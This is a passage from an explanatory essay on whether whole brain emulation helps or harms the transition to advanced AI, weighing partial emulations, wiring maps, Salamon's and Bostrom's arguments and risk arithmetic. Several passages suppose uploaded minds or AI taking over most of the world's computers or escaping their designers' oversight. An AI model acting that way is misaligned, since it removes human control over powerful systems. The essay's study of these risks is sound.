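Uploads could still matter for research if AI stalled while its agents were poor at planning experiments, but that weakness would have to last for decades for uploads to arrive in time to help. They could also matter if governments halted the development of more powerful AI and left emulation research alone. The 2026 analysis treats this as the most favourable case for uploads, but puts the chance that the world agrees to a halt and uploads then prove useful at only about 1 percent. That number is a guess, and people who expect AI to frighten governments into acting will put it higher.

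### What AI developers would use first

Emulation research could also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that anyone trying to copy a whole person would first produce partial brain emulations, which are models or methods that capture some of what makes brains intelligent without copying anyone. Examples would include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and a working account of how the cortex learns.

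The essay argues that because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, researchers will understand the easy parts years before the hard ones. They won't have an upload until they understand nearly all of the parts, but AI developers can use whatever works before then, combining it with their own methods and training the result to be useful. The essay therefore rates a complete solution as very good for humanity but anything between 5 and 95 percent of one as quite bad, because a partial solution would bring dangerous AI closer without providing any uploads to help.

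Secrecy might prevent this, but the work would take many years, and people who left the project would take their knowledge with them. A project could also try to copy the brain without understanding any of it. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, because every practical plan involves building small models to find out what the scan missed.

Engineers could use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. If they don't know how a type of synapse changes over several hours, for example, they could train a network to stand in for it. The resulting emulation might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, because it would learn in a way no human does. Training a system to be capable is easier than making it capable in a specifically human way, so each gap filled like this would tend to make the emulation more useful and less like a person.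 Leaving out slow changes altogether would avoid revealing how brains learn, but an emulation that can't learn would be about as useful as existing language models.

Some companies already want to build AI from what they find in brains. Flourish, a startup, is working on brain-inspired models that need much less electricity. It raised $500 million in 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Andregg says one of Eon's three aims is to discover the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented. The other two are medicine and uploading.

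Developers might not have to understand what they copy. A network could learn to predict recordings of brain activity, just as language models learn to predict text, and those recordings may contain parts of thinking that people never write down. One reader of the essay expects this kind of training to produce models that imitate a person for a limited number of seconds. A project that spent decades working up to a human brain would collect a lot of suitable data.

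Neuroscience has contributed little to recent advances in AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. According to the essay on net harm, neuroscience has contributed little because neuroscientists have worked out so little. If they got close to a real upload, their past contribution would be a poor guide to how much they would contribute then.

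How large the harm is depends on whether brains still contain useful methods that AI lacks. If they don't, partial emulations would be fairly harmless, but uploads would also contribute little to research. If they do, an upload might be worth having, and so might every partial result on the way to it. So it is hard to believe both that uploads would be powerful and that the research leading to them would be safe.

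### Maps of instinct

Byrnes doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it, but has defended wiring maps since 2023. A long reply to the essay makes the case for them. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned and shows little about how it learns. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and published thousands of papers on its circuits. Since the cortex is fairly uniform in design, mapping the rest might not add much that AI developers could use.

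The hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex, produce drives such as hunger, fear and the desire for company, using a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Biologists study about ten of these groups carefully each year, so at this pace they would need several centuries to study them all. A complete map would help them find the important groups much sooner. If biologists learned how brains produce kindness, AI designers might be able to give an AI similar motives.

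Marblestone and Payne propose their five maps partly for this purpose. They would compare male and female mice, prairie voles (which form lasting pairs), territorial tree shrews, and naked mole-rats (which live in cooperative colonies). Differences in wiring might then help explain differences in social behaviour.

The essay's author is only slightly persuaded. People have often justified AI research by saying it would help safety more than capabilities, and the author thinks the results have been bad. Someone might also use a published map in ways its makers didn't foresee.

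The defence of mapping is convincing only for projects that stop at the map. A connectome doesn't contain the rules for plasticity, so it would reveal little about learning and can't become an upload by itself. A company that wants uploads eventually has to find those rules, and then the original objection applies in full.

### Why some people want uploads first

Andregg accepts that superintelligent AI is coming and proposes uploading as a way for people to keep up. He says a good upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". An upload would have decent values from the start if the person scanned had them, whereas an AI company has to work out how to give its system such values.

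This depends on an extremely accurate copy. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change someone's personality, so an upload with slightly wrong chemistry might wake up effectively drunk or insane, according to the 2026 analysis. An upload with your values still might not be good for anyone else. People with great power over others have often treated them badly, and an upload that could copy and improve itself might have more power than any of them.

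Anna Salamon makes a more careful case in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman. She treats uploads as a temporary stage whose main purpose would be to design safer AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

Uploads would give a careful project more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in developing the atomic bomb. A project with a similar lead in uploading could run its uploaded researchers a thousand times faster than humans and do 4,000 years of safety work before anyone caught up. At five times human speed, the same lead would allow only 20 years.

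Salamon also expects uploads to be easier to oversee than people. A project could test the same person repeatedly from the same starting point, then give each copy a narrow role in which its behaviour was predictable. Faster hardware normally makes AI harder for its designers to follow, but uploaded designers running on the same hardware would speed up too and keep pace with the programs they were testing.

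Even so, Salamon calls a world of uploads unstable. If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded ones can do it sooner. Uploads might alter themselves until they were no longer recognisably human, or one group of copies might take over most of the world's computers. Competition could also erode their values. The world would eventually settle into a more lasting state, which could be extinction, totalitarian rule, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Salamon thinks uploads would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but is much less sure that anyone could make them arrive before AGI. Faster computers, better brain scans and better models of neurons would also help people build brain-like AI.

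### Surviving two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried that if uploads came first, people would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one: the arrival of uploads and then, probably soon afterwards, the arrival of AI far more capable than they are. If AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of uploads safely.

Uploads would therefore have to reduce the danger from AI by enough to make up for the danger they add. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if AI comes first, *e* the chance that uploads cause one, and *q* the chance that AI causes one after uploads have arrived safely. Uploading first is better if

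(1 − e)(1 − q) > 1 − p

The following table shows how low *q* would have to be.

| Risk if AI comes first (p) | q must be below this if uploads carry a 5% risk | q must be below this if uploads carry a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | impossible |
| 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

Someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to end in disaster should welcome uploads even if they would make AI only slightly safer, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would need uploads to cut it roughly in half, even if uploads were themselves fairly safe. People who agree about the effects of uploads can therefore still disagree about whether uploads should come before AI, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

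The first transition might come with some warning. 80,000 Hours points out in *Whole brain emulation* that researchers would emulate simpler animals such as worms before humans, which would give society time to prepare. Partial emulations make this less reassuring, since AI developers could start using the methods while researchers were still emulating simple animals.

### Letting AI improve the brain

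Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligent AI with the right goals could safely improve a brain. This implies the opposite order, in which a trustworthy AI comes first and better human minds come afterwards.

Such an AI would presumably propose far fewer bad changes. In the earlier example with backups, if 90 percent of proposals are sound instead of 10 percent, the chance that twenty accepted changes contain no hidden fault rises from 18 to 98 percent, even if the tests get no better. Brains would still be fragile when altered, but finding the limits would hurt fewer people.

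AI is already helping with the first steps toward emulation. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the coming progress in the study of brain wiring, including models that predict how circuits behave. Cheap, capable AI could remove most of the work of tracing neurons, which used to be the largest cost of making a map of brain wiring.

Other steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how they change. Preparing a brain for scanning takes at least several weeks, and a careful project would test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent help, the first human emulation would take six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. Someone who wants to become an upload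 could easily wait that long, but it could be far too late for uploads to keep the AI under control.

Yudkowsky's order also requires somebody to build a trustworthy superintelligence, and he now thinks people would have to become smarter first. The two plans are compatible if the early improvements are small. Slightly smarter researchers would work on alignment, and larger changes to the mind would wait for an AI they could trust to design them. Unless governments hold back more powerful AI in the meantime, AI companies will build the first superintelligence, and people will be able to improve their minds safely only if its goals include helping them.
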